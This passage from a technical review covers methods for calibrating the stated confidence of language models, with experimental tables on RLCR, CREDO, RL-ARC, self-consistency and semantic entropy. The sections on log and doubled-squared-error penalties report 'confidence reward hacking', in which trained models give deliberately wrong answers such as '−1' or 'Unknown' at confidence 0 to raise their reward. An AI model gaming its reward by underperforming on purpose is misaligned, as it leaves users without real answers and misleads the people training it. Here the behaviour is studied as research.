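(The last step works because y is 0 or 1, so y² = y.) RLCR thus gives equal weight to cautious and incautious users when training a model.

### Why a logarithmic penalty can fail

Log loss is a proper scoring rule too, so it might seem an equally good penalty. With log loss in place of the squared error, an honest report earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

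At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. A model could get a higher reward, 0, by giving a useless answer that it can recognize as wrong and accurately stating a confidence of 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. With the log penalty, such hacking raises the expected reward whenever the chance p of being correct is below about 65%. Doubling the weight of the squared-error penalty creates the same problem, because the expected reward for reporting p honestly is then p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative for every p between 0 and 0.5.

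They also derive a general test. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer at confidence q and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence and honest effort both pay if

f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q ≤ 0 for every q between 0 and 1

and if, as confidence approaches 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. For RLCR both ratios are −2, and both rewards approach 0, so it passes the second condition with nothing to spare. Doubling the squared error lowers the reward for a correct answer at confidence 0 to −1, and the log penalty lowers it without limit.

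### Training with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with public weights, to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They used 32 attempts at each question. They also rewarded the model for keeping to this format.

One version was trained on 20,000 questions based on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the required paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had to guess. Another version was trained on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers.

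One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but the relevant paragraphs had been removed from the text. The RLVR model answered "American". The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4 and noted that the text mentioned French and Italian films but no nationality. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so "French" would count as wrong under the researchers' exact string matching.

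For comparison they also trained an external calibrator, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B that estimated whether the RLVR model's answers were correct. Each cell gives accuracy / ECE / AUROC:

| | HotpotQA | Six other tests | Maths | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 | 56.1% / 0.39 / 0.56 | 47.8% / 0.45 / 0.53 |
| RLVR | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 | 72.9% / 0.26 / 0.47 | 52.5% / 0.49 / 0.52 |
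| RLVR with calibrator | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 | 72.9% / 0.10 / 0.78 | 52.5% / 0.33 / 0.55 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 | 72.7% / 0.10 / 0.67 | 50.9% / 0.25 / 0.60 |

(The first two columns of results are for training on HotpotQA and the last two for training on maths.)

On the kind of question it was trained on, RLCR removed most of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It was not clearly better than the calibrator on these questions. The two had the same ECE on maths, and the calibrator separated correct answers from wrong ones much better. RLCR did better on unfamiliar tests, especially after training on HotpotQA, where its AUROC was 0.68 and the calibrator's was 0.58. RLCR needs only one model, whereas the calibrator requires training and running two.

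An ECE of 0.21 is still high, and it is an average over tests where the model was overconfident and tests where it was underconfident. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA got 12% of answers right and had an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30. If nearly all of the error on each test went one way, its average confidence was about 0.46 on the hard test and 0.61 on the easy one, so its confidence rose much less than its accuracy. The RLVR model had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, because it was always close to certain and happened to be right 91% of the time.

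The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When told to skip the analysis, the RLCR model wrote less than half as much text, and its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On maths the analyses tended to be generic, so the researchers tried a short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, using 500 analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78, level with the calibrator, but accuracy on the five other tests fell to 43.8%. The model often reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

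RLCR also calibrated two other models better than RLVR did. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.38 with RLVR and 0.09 with RLCR. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-8B, at 0.36 versus 0.23.

### Gaming in practice

Damani and colleagues built a small task to test whether a model would find the loophole in the log penalty. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could instead answer −1, which was always wrong, and give a confidence of 0. When trained with the log penalty, the model answered −1 nearly every time, so its accuracy fell to zero while its ECE was perfect. When trained with the RLCR reward, it made real predictions, with 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

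They found no such gaming on HotpotQA. The log version reached an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than RLCR on both. It was therefore still unclear whether the loophole mattered outside artificial tasks.

Tan and colleagues found that it does. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, with different rewards on HotpotQA, on a version of it with two paragraphs removed at random, and on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems. These are the resulting accuracies:

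| Reward | HotpotQA | Paragraphs removed, easy | Paragraphs removed, medium | Paragraphs removed, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 65.0% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Squared error counted double | 65.1% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Log penalty | 64.7% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

With the squared error counted double, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy questions with missing paragraphs and more than half on the hard ones. The formula predicts this pattern, since gaming increases the reward only when a correct answer is unlikely. Some of the models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On ordinary HotpotQA, where the model was right about two thirds of the time, hardly anything changed, which may partly explain why the earlier experiment found no gaming.

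The RLCR reward worked well, although accuracy on DeepMath was 1.4 to 2.1 points lower than with a reward for correctness alone. But passing the test does not guarantee good training. Another reward that passes it, a hybrid of squared error and log loss, lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%. A log penalty can be safe in practice if its weight is small enough. Tan and colleagues saw no sign of models gaming the reward with a weight of about 0.19.

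### Confidence that bunches on a few values

The derivation shows which confidence earns the highest reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it, because a model learns only from the confidence values it writes. Wang and colleagues found that three recent reasoning models, before any confidence training, gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many responses were wrong.

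They prove that the push towards any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already writes that value. In an invented example, the right confidence is 0.3 and the model writes either 0.95 or 0.3. If it writes 0.3 half the time, the push towards 0.3 is about 25 times as strong as if it writes 0.3 once in a hundred attempts. A model that is almost always overconfident therefore gets very little correction.

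When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on maths problems, the ECE fell during training but the AUROC didn't rise. The model mostly shifted between a few high confidence values. On a harder maths test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Even so, the finished model's average AUROC on eight maths tests was 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the untrained model.

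They address this with the supervised stage described in the previous section, which teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. Because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1, this stage trains on equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. Starting RLCR from this stage lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, which were not in the training data. The supervised stage alone had a higher ECE than 0.182 on the general questions, so both stages contributed.

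The same start also reduced the ECE of four other reinforcement learning methods on general questions. The reduction ranged from 0.05 for Rewarding Doubt, which trains only the confidence of a model that has already learned to reason, to 0.31 for C3RL. For DCPO, which rewards the answer and the confidence separately, the ECE fell from 0.324 to 0.173.

Other researchers have seen the same bunching of confidences. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-14B was trained with an RLCR-style reward, its average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Calibration did not come easily in this run, but the run was only lightly tuned, so it doesn't show that calibration was impossible. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that RLCR's confidences cluster at the high end.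 In its comparison, RLCR has the best ECE on familiar questions but not on unfamiliar ones.

### CREDO: reading the confidence from two tokens

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, attribute the problem to having the model write its confidence as a number. The model picks "0.9" or "0.8" partly at random, and training can only reward or penalise the number it picked. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculates the confidence from the tokens' logits, as PINOCCHIO does with its two answer tokens.

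CREDO's confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the model's weights, so training can reduce its squared error directly. The target is the average of the answer's own label and the model's success rate over eight attempts at the question. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts whose outcome differed most from the confidence, such as confident mistakes.

These are results for Qwen3-8B on maths, from one training run per method:

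| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated number | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence output | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| Two tokens, trained only through the reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

Reading two tokens is not enough on its own, since calibration is worse without the direct training (fourth row). In the third row, the model learned from correctness alone, and an added output learned to predict whether each answer was right, much like the calibrators in earlier sections. This simple combination beats RLCR on every measure and comes close to CREDO's ECE, which weakens the case for CREDO. CREDO's clearest advantage over it is accuracy, and part of that advantage comes from the extra weight on surprising outcomes. Without that weighting, CREDO's accuracy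 is 72.1%.

RLCR does poorly here. Its ECE is hardly better than the correctness reward's, and its accuracy is 3.5 points lower. Averaged over three runs, its calibration looks somewhat better, with an ECE of 0.159 against 0.199.

The finer scale also lets users choose more precisely how confident an answer must be before they accept it. On maths, CREDO gave 372 possible cut-offs, compared with 15 for RLCR. CREDO was also better calibrated on an unfamiliar subject, with an ECE of 0.117 on maths after training on programming, compared with 0.170 for RLCR. But CREDO's confidence comes from logits, so someone with black-box access can see it only if the model's owner provides it, whereas RLCR's confidence is part of the generated text.

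### RL-ARC: confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, therefore ask for two numbers, a confidence q in the answer and a confidence r in the reasoning. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a penalty:

- if the answer is correct: λ₁ × (q − r)²
- if the answer is wrong: λ₂ × r²

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. No one labels the reasoning as good or bad, so r depends only on the model's own judgement and whether the answer was right.

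Lee and Lee trained two models on maths problems. Each cell gives accuracy / ECE / AUROC:

| | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, other tests | Qwen3-8B, maths | Qwen3-8B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 56.9% / 0.40 / 0.45 | 47.6% / 0.50 / 0.50 | 66.6% / 0.32 / 0.66 | 47.2% / 0.48 / 0.55 |
| RLCR | 54.8% / 0.22 / 0.58 | 46.0% / 0.20 / 0.54 | 66.0% / 0.16 / 0.76 | 51.0% / 0.22 / 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% / 0.18 / 0.60 | 47.3% / 0.16 / 0.54 | 66.1% / 0.15 / 0.83 | 51.6% / 0.17 / 0.69 |

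RL-ARC reduces RLCR's ECE by 0.01 to 0.05 and recovers most of the accuracy that RLCR lost with Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC barely changes for Qwen2.5-7B but rises for Qwen3-8B.

Some of the lower ECE may come from a general push towards lower confidence. Together, the two penalties break the property RLCR was designed to have, that reporting q = p earns the most. If both weights are 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being correct, the best report is 0.4 for the answer and 0.2 for the reasoning. Understating confidence in this way helps a model that is usually overconfident, but it cannot be the whole explanation. With only the penalty on wrong answers, q = p is again the best report, yet the ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.15, slightly lower than with both penalties. With only the penalty on correct answers, it was 0.21, no better than RLCR.

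### Targets based on how much answers vary

All of these rewards depend on whether an answer is right, and a single right-or-wrong result says little about a probability. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace it with a target computed in advance. They sample several answers to each question, turn them into embeddings and measure how widely these spread, using a quantity called von Neumann entropy. Platt scaling, fitted on labelled answers, converts the spread into a probability u* that the answer is wrong. The model then sees a question and a finished answer, reasons about its uncertainty and states a probability u. The reward is

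1 − max(0.05, |u − u*|)

so any statement within 0.05 of the target earns the full amount. An absolute difference is not a proper penalty against right-or-wrong labels, as the first section showed, but it works here because each question has one fixed target. The model also has no way to game this reward by answering badly, because the answer already exists.

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia and on questions from Google searches. They compared their reward with one based on the Brier score alone, which, unlike RLCR, has no reward for correctness.

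| | Familiar questions: ECE / AUROC | School maths problems: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with written reasoning | 0.342 / 0.662 | 0.223 / 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 / 0.834 | 0.333 / 0.669 |
| Entropy-based reward | 0.072 / 0.815 | 0.032 / 0.667 |

The entropy-based targets halved the ECE on familiar questions and reduced it to about a tenth on the maths problems, which the model had not trained on. They did not improve the AUROC. The maths result is impressive, but it comes from one model and one test. A low ECE on one test can be partly luck, as with RLVR on CommonsenseQA.

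As with the group labels of Lin and colleagues, correct and wrong answers to the same question get the same confidence target, and that target is too high when the model repeats a mistake in every sample. But after training, the model needs only one response to give an estimate that would otherwise require a batch of sampled answers.

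## Asking for a confidence and sampling several answers: Xiong and colleagues

Text-only methods work with an unmodified model. The two main kinds are asking the model for a confidence and sampling several answers. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tested these separately and together. They split the problem into three choices: how to word the prompt, how to get several answers, and how to turn those answers into one confidence.

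### Five ways to ask

- **Plain.** The model gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. In the paper's example, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the model answers 3 bolts with a confidence of 85%.
- **Step by step.** The model writes out its reasoning first, then the answer and the confidence.
- **Self-probing.** The model answers in one session. A new session shows it the question with that answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. The idea comes from people, who often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own.
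- **Multi-step.** The model breaks the problem into steps and gives a confidence for each. The product is the overall confidence, so six steps at 95% give 0.95⁶, or about 0.74.
- **Top-K.** The model lists its K best guesses, each with a probability. Having to name alternatives should make it less sure of the first one.

### Getting several answers and combining them

The simplest way to get several answers is to repeat the prompt, because a model picks each token partly at random. Xiong and colleagues also tried rephrasing the question and adding a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer might be" followed by a random wrong answer. The hint should not change the answer if the model has learned the correct one. The hints ranged from vague memories to claims that cited Wikipedia, but on one set of questions the AUROC was between 0.608 and 0.620 for every type of hint.

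Suppose a model answers a question five times. This example is invented:

| Sample | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1912 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1912 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1912 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1913 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1913 | 0.60 |

Self-consistency is the share of samples that match the answer being scored. With M samples a₁ to a_M, and with [aᵢ = a] equal to 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the confidence in answer a is

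(1/M) × Σᵢ [aᵢ = a]

For 1912 this is 3/5 = 0.6. The second method, a confidence-weighted average, counts each sample in proportion to its stated confidence cᵢ:

Σᵢ [aᵢ = a] × cᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ

For 1912 this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 4.00 = 0.675. It is higher than 0.6 because the model gave lower confidences when it answered 1913.

The weights matter little if a model always states high confidence. If it gave 0.95 with every answer of 1912 and 0.80 with every answer of 1913, the result would be 0.64, close to plain consistency. The formula also cancels out the overall level of confidence, so five identical answers get a confidence of 1 whether the model stated 95% each time or 20%.

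The third method, pair ranking, works with the top-K prompt and ignores the stated percentages. It uses only the order in which each response lists its guesses. It looks for a set of probabilities P, adding up to 1 over all the candidate answers, that best explains those orders, on the assumption that

Pr(u comes before v) = P(u) / (P(u) + P(v))

This holds exactly if the model draws its guesses one after another from P without repeating any. If all five responses list both 1912 and 1913, and three put 1912 first, the best fit is P(1912) = 0.6, the same value that consistency gives. The two methods differ when there are more candidates. If consistency counts only first guesses, it gives no probability to an answer that always comes second, while pair ranking gives it some.

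### What stated confidence looked like in 2023

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and LLaMA 2 70B. Their eight datasets covered school maths (GSM8K and SVAMP), working out dates, counting objects, common sense, sports, professional law and business ethics.

With the plain prompt, the models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, whether their answers were right or wrong. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. The average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also had the best average AUROC, at only 0.627. Its AUROC was high on GSM8K (0.810) but close to chance on counting objects (0.520). Telling GPT-3.5 that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" made almost no difference.

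The other prompts helped, for different reasons. These are GPT-3.5's averages over five of the datasets, calculated from the paper's separate results:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Step by step | 67% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Multi-step | 64% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Top-K | 45% | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Reasoning step by step raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and lowered the ECE by 0.16. The model still stated about 92% on average, so the ECE fell because it was right more often. On GSM8K with this prompt, GPT-4 was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% for every answer. Its ECE was a low 0.064, but its stated confidence gave no information about which answers were wrong.

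Xiong and colleagues explain most of the improvement from top-K in the same way, but its accuracy was lower than the plain prompt's, so the stated confidences must have fallen, to an average of 63% at most. (Another table in the paper gives a higher ECE for top-K, 0.25, which would allow an average of about 70%.) Top-K was also the only one of these prompts that clearly improved the AUROC. Its disadvantage is that the model guesses without reasoning first. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 got 23% of the problems right with top-K and 80% when it reasoned step by step.

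No prompt was best everywhere. On GPT-4, self-probing improved most consistently on the plain prompt, but all the gains were smaller on that model. Xiong and colleagues also found that stated confidence was not far behind token probabilities on GPT-3, with AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.605 respectively, both close to chance.

### Five answers instead of one

The largest improvement came from asking more than once. Xiong and colleagues took five step-by-step answers from GPT-3.5 to each question and used self-consistency as the confidence:

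| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, stated confidence | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Five answers, same prompt repeated | 0.187 | 0.730 |
| Five answers, misleading hints | 0.173 | 0.696 |
| Five answers, question rephrased | 0.243 | 0.692 |

Much of the rise from 0.564 to 0.730 comes from GSM8K, where the AUROC went from 0.548 to 0.927. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some common sense, it went from 0.598 to 0.608. One likely reason is that wrong answers to a maths problem tend to differ, since a wrong calculation can end in almost any number, whereas at least three of five yes-or-no answers must agree even if the model is guessing.

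GSM8K also accounts for most of the advantage of sampling over a good prompt. On the other four datasets, sampling five step-by-step answers gave an average AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.669 for a single top-K answer. Taking more than five samples helped slightly, but the gains levelled off before 13, the largest number the researchers tried.

Xiong and colleagues then compared the three ways of combining answers. They used GPT-4, the top-K prompt and five repeated samples on six datasets:

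| | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.120 | 0.669 |
| Confidence-weighted average | 0.148 | 0.669 |
| Pair ranking | 0.069 | 0.676 |

According to the paper's text, pair ranking can reduce the ECE "to as low as 0.028" on average, but 0.028 is the result for sports questions alone. The mean is 0.069, which is still clearly the best of the three.

The text also recommends the confidence-weighted average for detecting wrong answers. It had the best AUROC on five of the six datasets, but it scored 0.410 on GSM8K, worse than chance, and its mean AUROC was the same as plain consistency's. On GPT-3.5 with step-by-step prompts, it did slightly better than plain consistency (0.745 against 0.730). Its reported mean ECE of 0.148 seems to be a misprint, since the six dataset values average 0.115.

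Xiong and colleagues recommend running the top-K prompt several times and combining the responses by pair ranking if the exact probability matters, or by confidence-weighting if the aim is to catch errors. Given the means above, pair ranking looks safer for both purposes. None of the combinations did well on professional law, where GPT-4's AUROC stayed between 0.66 and 0.68.

### A more favourable study from the same year

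The top-K prompt comes from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), who worked on the same problem at about the same time in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They studied models fine-tuned with human feedback, which can skew token probabilities, and asked whether the confidence a model states might be a better guide.

For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probability for its answer, often with about half the ECE. That probability was estimated by drawing ten samples and counting how many agreed, which is essentially self-consistency. The result is therefore the opposite of most of Xiong and colleagues' comparisons, in which agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence.

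The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Tian and colleagues used short factual questions, such as trivia and school science. Xiong and colleagues found that sampling helped most on problems that need several steps of reasoning, which Tian and colleagues did not include. Both groups agree that asking for several guesses with probabilities makes a model's confidence more realistic.

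Tian and colleagues' results are less informative about whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC they report is the area under a curve of accuracy as the model answers more of the questions, starting with those it is most confident about. A more accurate model gets a higher AUC even if its confidences are no better at ranking answers, so these figures can't be compared with the AUROCs above.

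### Reasoning models state their confidence better

The models in both studies wrote short answers, or a few lines of reasoning if the prompt asked for them. Reasoning models write much longer chains of reasoning, trying alternatives, checking results and backtracking. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with non-reasoning models built on the same base models. Each model chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Across six datasets, the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

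Better accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary version (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

To find out which part of the reasoning helps, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

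| Reasoning the model saw | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without its assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and the backtracking hurt calibration the most. This fits the idea behind top-K, that a model becomes more realistic when it considers other answers. However, the edit left only the text that supported the final answer, and such one-sided text might make any reader overconfident.

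Ordinary models can also benefit from this slower style of reasoning without any training. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of it into the prompt for the ordinary version of GLM-4, the model's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Adding "Wait" at the end of reasoning models' reasoning to extend it did not reliably improve calibration further.

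Researchers disagree about how much reasoning helps. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models often state confidence above 85%, particularly when they are wrong, and that deeper reasoning makes them more overconfident. The high stated confidence is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' results, because a model can be better calibrated than its ordinary version and still be overconfident. The effect of deeper reasoning is harder to reconcile with their results, since they found that calibration gradually improved as the reasoning went on. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) supports Yoon and colleagues, and recommends giving a model enough computing time before trusting its stated confidence.

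The habits that Xiong and colleagues described have weakened since 2023 but not disappeared. In a test by Michael and colleagues in 2026, 91.4% of the confidences stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% of those stated by reasoning models. The reasoning models' stated confidence also tracked their chance of being right more closely. Small models have changed least. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that ordinary chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state a confidence close to the maximum more than 90% of the time. Even reasoning models still rarely state low values. The reasoning model that Yoon and colleagues edited seldom stated less than 55%, much like the models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026.

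### Two samples from a reasoning model

If a reasoning model already compares several possible answers before giving one, asking it again may add little. Each extra sample also takes a lot of computation, because the model writes out its whole reasoning again. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra samples help. They used three models with public weights (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) and 17 tasks in maths, science and the humanities. They collected ten samples for every question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from these to see how well each method works with two, five or eight samples.

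They compared three scores for the most common answer. The first is the average stated confidence of the samples that gave this answer. In the invented example above, that is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.90. The second is self-consistency, which is 0.6, and the third is the average of the first two, 0.75. Unlike the 2023 confidence-weighted average, this third score is lower when all the stated confidences are low, so five identical answers at 20% each would get 0.6 instead of 1.

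These are the average AUROCs:

| | Maths | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, two samples | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency, two samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
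| Both combined, eight samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Stated confidence does better than self-consistency in all three areas, with either two samples or eight. Combining both signals with two samples does better than using either one alone with eight. Going from two samples to eight with the combined method adds between 0.02 and 0.04.

Some tasks were exceptions to these averages. With eight samples, self-consistency beat stated confidence on four of the 17 tasks: competition maths, law, physics and engineering. The gap was large on competition maths (0.900 against 0.817), but that task has only 60 problems. On competition maths, law and graduate-level science questions, combining the two signals over two samples did slightly worse than using the better single signal over eight.

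The combination works so well with two samples because stated confidence breaks ties in self-consistency. With two samples, self-consistency is either 1 if the answers agree or 0.5 if they don't, which leaves many ties, and a tie counts as only half in the AUROC. If a model states 95% both times, an equal mix of the two signals is 0.975 when the answers agree and 0.725 when they differ. That drop of 0.25 is larger than most differences between stated confidences, so disagreement usually moves an answer well down the ranking. Del and colleagues found almost the same AUROC for any mix that gave both signals some weight.

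The two signals also carry different information when there are few samples. Their rankings of the answers are only weakly related with two samples and become more alike as the number of samples grows. The relation is weakest in maths, where combining the signals helps most.

Part of the improvement in maths may come from a weak starting point. The main experiment used a prompt that asks the model to reflect on its certainty. When Del and colleagues compared six ways of asking, this prompt had an AUROC of 0.694 in maths, compared with 0.732 for a plain request for a confidence. More elaborate prompts, and a second pass in which the model judged its own reasoning, helped little or not at all in any area. Prompt wording mattered much more for GPT-3.5.

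GSM8K appears in both experiments and shows how much has changed:

| AUROC on GSM8K | GPT-3.5 (2023) | Three reasoning models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.548 | 0.687 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.927 | 0.682 |

Sampling five answers used to give a far better estimate of confidence than asking the model to state its confidence once, but now it is no better. GPT-3.5 got about 80% of these problems right, and the reasoning models got about 94%. Many of GPT-3.5's mistakes were probably slips that a second attempt would not repeat. A reasoning model has already checked its work, so its remaining mistakes may mostly be ones it makes every time. Del and colleagues tested this directly by running gpt-oss-20b with short and long reasoning on the same token budget. Self-consistency was markedly weaker with long reasoning, which supports this explanation.

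Del and colleagues measured how well the two signals rank answers, but did not measure calibration. They chose AUROC because neither signal is a reliable probability by itself. Anyone who needs a probability would have to correct the scores with labelled answers, for example by Platt scaling. Most of their tasks are multiple-choice and the rest have numerical answers, so a program can easily tell whether two answers agree. Free-text answers would first have to be grouped by meaning, as in semantic entropy.

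## Measuring disagreement in meaning: semantic entropy

Asked several times for the capital of Vanuatu, a model might write "Port Vila", "It's Port Vila" and "Vanuatu's capital is Port Vila". A program that looks for exact matches would count three different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published a larger study, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in *Nature*.

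### From samples to a score

1. The target model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. A second model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
3. With p(c) for the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

The result is in bits. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and highest if they all mean different things.

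The entailment has to run in both directions because a precise answer entails a vague one but not the reverse. For example, "1 October 1998" entails "1998", which leaves the day open. The second model also takes the question as input, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained to classify entailment. They checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

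There are two ways to get p(c). The original method adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. In an example from the 2023 paper, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Without grouping, the entropy is 1.36 bits. With the first two answers grouped together, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.94 and 0.33.)

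The other method, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses the share of samples in each group. Only this version works with black-box access. These are three invented sets of five answers about Vanuatu:

| Five sampled answers | Group sizes | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Port Vila, It's Port Vila, Honiara, Suva, Luganville | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 bits |
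| Port Vila, in five phrasings | 5 | 0 bits |
| Honiara, in five phrasings | 5 | 0 bits |

For the scattered answers, the calculation is −0.4 × log₂ 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 + 1.39 = 1.92. The highest possible value for five samples is log₂ 5, or 2.32. The method's main weakness is that five wrong answers that agree get the same perfect score of 0 as five right ones.

Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so "Port Vila" and "Suva" in the scattered set both get 1.92 bits, although "Port Vila" came up twice as often. The score isn't a probability, so the studies mostly report AUROC, treating low entropy as high confidence.

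### The tests of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested the token-weighted version on OPT, a family of models with public weights. With the largest model they used, which has 30 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Just counting the groups gave AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66. Ten answers to a trivia question had 1.9 different meanings on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

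In the *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues narrowed the aim to detecting what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that they change with the random choice of tokens. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

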